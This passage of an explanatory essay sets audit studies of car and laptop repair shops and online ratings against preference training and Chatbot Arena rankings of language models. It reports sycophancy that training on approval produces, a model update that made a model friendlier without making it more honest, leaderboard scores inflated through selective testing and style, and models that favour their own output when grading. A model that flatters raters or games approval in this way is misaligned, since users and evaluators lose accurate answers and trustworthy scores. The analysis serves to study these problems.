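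Conformity to prior beliefs carries over most directly to preference training because it doesn't require repeated dealings. A rater judging a single answer can reason exactly as the newspaper reader does. The model needs no separate information about the rater's opinion if the belief is widespread or the prompt reveals it. This could explain some of the sycophancy in models trained on approval, and it suggests that even careful raters would contribute to it if they lacked the relevant facts. A possible remedy is to show raters the outcome or other independent evidence before they judge.

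### Repeat customers and online ratings

In a study published in 2012, Henry Schneider tested the value of repeat business by taking a car with known faults to 40 garages undercover. He told the mechanics that the car sometimes failed to start, but only 27 garages told him about the loose battery cable. Only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine, and 10 recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need.

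Schneider also compared how garages treated customers who appeared to be passing through and customers who might return. The prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the service. A customer who cannot tell that the garage overlooked the coolant will not go elsewhere because of it. Similarly, in the 2011 laboratory experiment, undertreatment without safeguards was as common when buyers could recognize sellers as when they could not. Reputation also had only small and inconsistent effects on GPT-5.1 sellers in Erlei and Meub's simulated markets.

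The internet might help customers find out what is wrong or whom to trust. Kerschbamer and colleagues tested both with computer repairs in Germany. They loosened the memory modules in identical laptops, so that the screen stayed black and the machine beeped. A repair shop only had to push the modules back in. A website that explains such beeps lists the memory as the first possible cause and the main board as the second, so a customer who looked it up could easily misdiagnose the fault.

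In the first part of the study, the researchers emailed 119 shops and varied what the customer wrote. The helpers who then delivered the laptops did not know what the emails contained. Nearly every shop fixed the laptop, but prices differed widely.

| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Only a description of the symptoms | €38 |
| A correct guess that the memory was the problem | €45 |
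| A price limit of €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess that the main board was the problem | €85 |
| A price limit of €200 | €87 |

The average price for the wrong guess includes one bill of €450 and falls to €67 without it. The differences among the first three rows were not statistically significant, but the wrong guess and the high limit clearly raised the price. Shops claimed to have done unrelated work on 22% of the laptops in the last two groups, compared with 7% in the others. Extra time spent following a false lead is an unlikely explanation, because 26 of 30 repair shops in a later survey thought a wrong guess would not lengthen the job.

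A customer who looks up a problem and guesses the cause doesn't know whether the guess is right, so mentioning it could raise the bill and has no clear prospect of lowering it. Kerschbamer and colleagues advise customers not to share such guesses, though they say a correct one might help when the fault is harder to diagnose.

Ratings were more useful. In the second part, the researchers took the same faulty laptops to 58 shops in Berlin, all with at least three online reviews. Every shop fixed the laptop. The better-rated half charged €43 on average, compared with €60 in the other half. The difference only just reached statistical significance. Ratings were not assigned at random, so something else about the better-rated shops may explain their lower prices, but if the correlation is real, customers can still use ratings to find a cheaper repair.

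Ratings predicted fair prices even though reviewers could hardly tell what repair their computers had needed. Two assistants who coded roughly 3,000 reviews found that star ratings depended mostly on friendliness and on whether the repair had worked. Shops that did well on these visible qualities apparently also cheated less. Kerschbamer and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that honest people tend to be more agreeable.

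Fake reviews may weaken this link. The review website Yelp uses software to separate reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. In Berlin, it recommended only 23% of reviews. Recommended positive reviews were associated with lower prices, while unrecommended ones were associated with higher prices. The unrecommended group also had a larger share of five-star ratings (76%, compared with 54%), which fits the suspicion that some shops had arranged for positive reviews.

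The laptop study therefore offers only limited reason for optimism about ratings of language models. In people, friendliness and honesty may have a common cause, such as a considerate character. Preference training can make a model friendlier without making it more honest, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update after OpenAI added users' ratings to the reward. Raters then can't reliably judge a model's hidden qualities, such as honesty, by visible ones such as friendliness.

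Customers can also reward the wrong thing even when they react strongly. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* studied car emissions inspections in California, where an inspector may be tempted to fail a clean car to sell a repair. Owners were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This discourages firms from inventing faults, but it would reward a firm just as much for passing a dirty car.

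### Ranking models by votes

The best-known public ranking of language models comes from Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. Visitors see the names of the two competing models only after voting, so a famous name cannot sway the vote. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes, as a developer does when training a reward model, but gives each model a single score instead of scoring each answer. A 100-point lead means the higher-ranked model wins about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead means it wins about 53%.

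The ranking meets two of the conditions for a working reputation, because it attributes each vote to a model and publishes the result. It does much less well on another condition, that voters observe outcomes, because visitors generally vote right after reading, when they know whether a poem is funny but not whether medical advice was sound.

Answers can also win votes by their appearance. In 2024, the site's operators began to estimate how much style contributes, by adding a term to the formula:

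$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\gamma\cdot(s_A-s_B)\big).$$

Here *r* is a model's score, *s* describes the style of its answer, and γ measures the effect of style on votes. The style features are the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.405 on the formula's scale, and its longer answers contribute 0.3 to that lead. The corrected lead is 0.105, so the model would win about 53% of votes if the styles were the same.

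In the operators' analysis, length mattered far more than the other features. The correction lowered the rank of some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, and raised the rank of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It cannot fully separate style from substance, because a longer answer may also be more complete. It also cannot help when a wrong answer has the same length and layout as the right one, which could be true of the reassuring and warning answers about ibuprofen.

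In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place, but the site had ranked an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the site tested the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed their rules.

Later that month, Singh and co-authors published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help the two companies tailor models to its visitors.

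Selective testing can inflate a score through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. The operators disputed the paper's figures and simulations. They said that any developer could test models before release, that they published scores only for models the public could use, and that new votes kept correcting those scores. They also saw nothing wrong with a developer picking the version people liked best.

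New votes should remove an advantage that was due to luck, but they do not remove one that comes from choosing the version of a model that voters like most. Choosing this way is a form of training on approval that selects among models instead of answers. Whether it is harmless depends on whether visitors can judge what they are voting on. They can usually judge the style of a letter but often can't judge an answer about a drug interaction.

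The site became a company in 2025 and is now called Arena. Its main text ranking corrects for style by default, and a separate ranking covers expert-level prompts. People who write such prompts may know more than the average visitor, but they may also be asking because they don't know the answer. The company also sells evaluation services to AI developers, so some of the developers whose models it ranks can be its customers.

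### The same models graded by hand

A buyer with the necessary expertise can compare models on tasks from its own work. The research group Epoch AI did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), grading six recent models by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. The gap shows that two models with similar public scores can differ in their value to a particular buyer, but it is not evidence about Arena, because Epoch's index is not based on votes. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to leave such grading to them.
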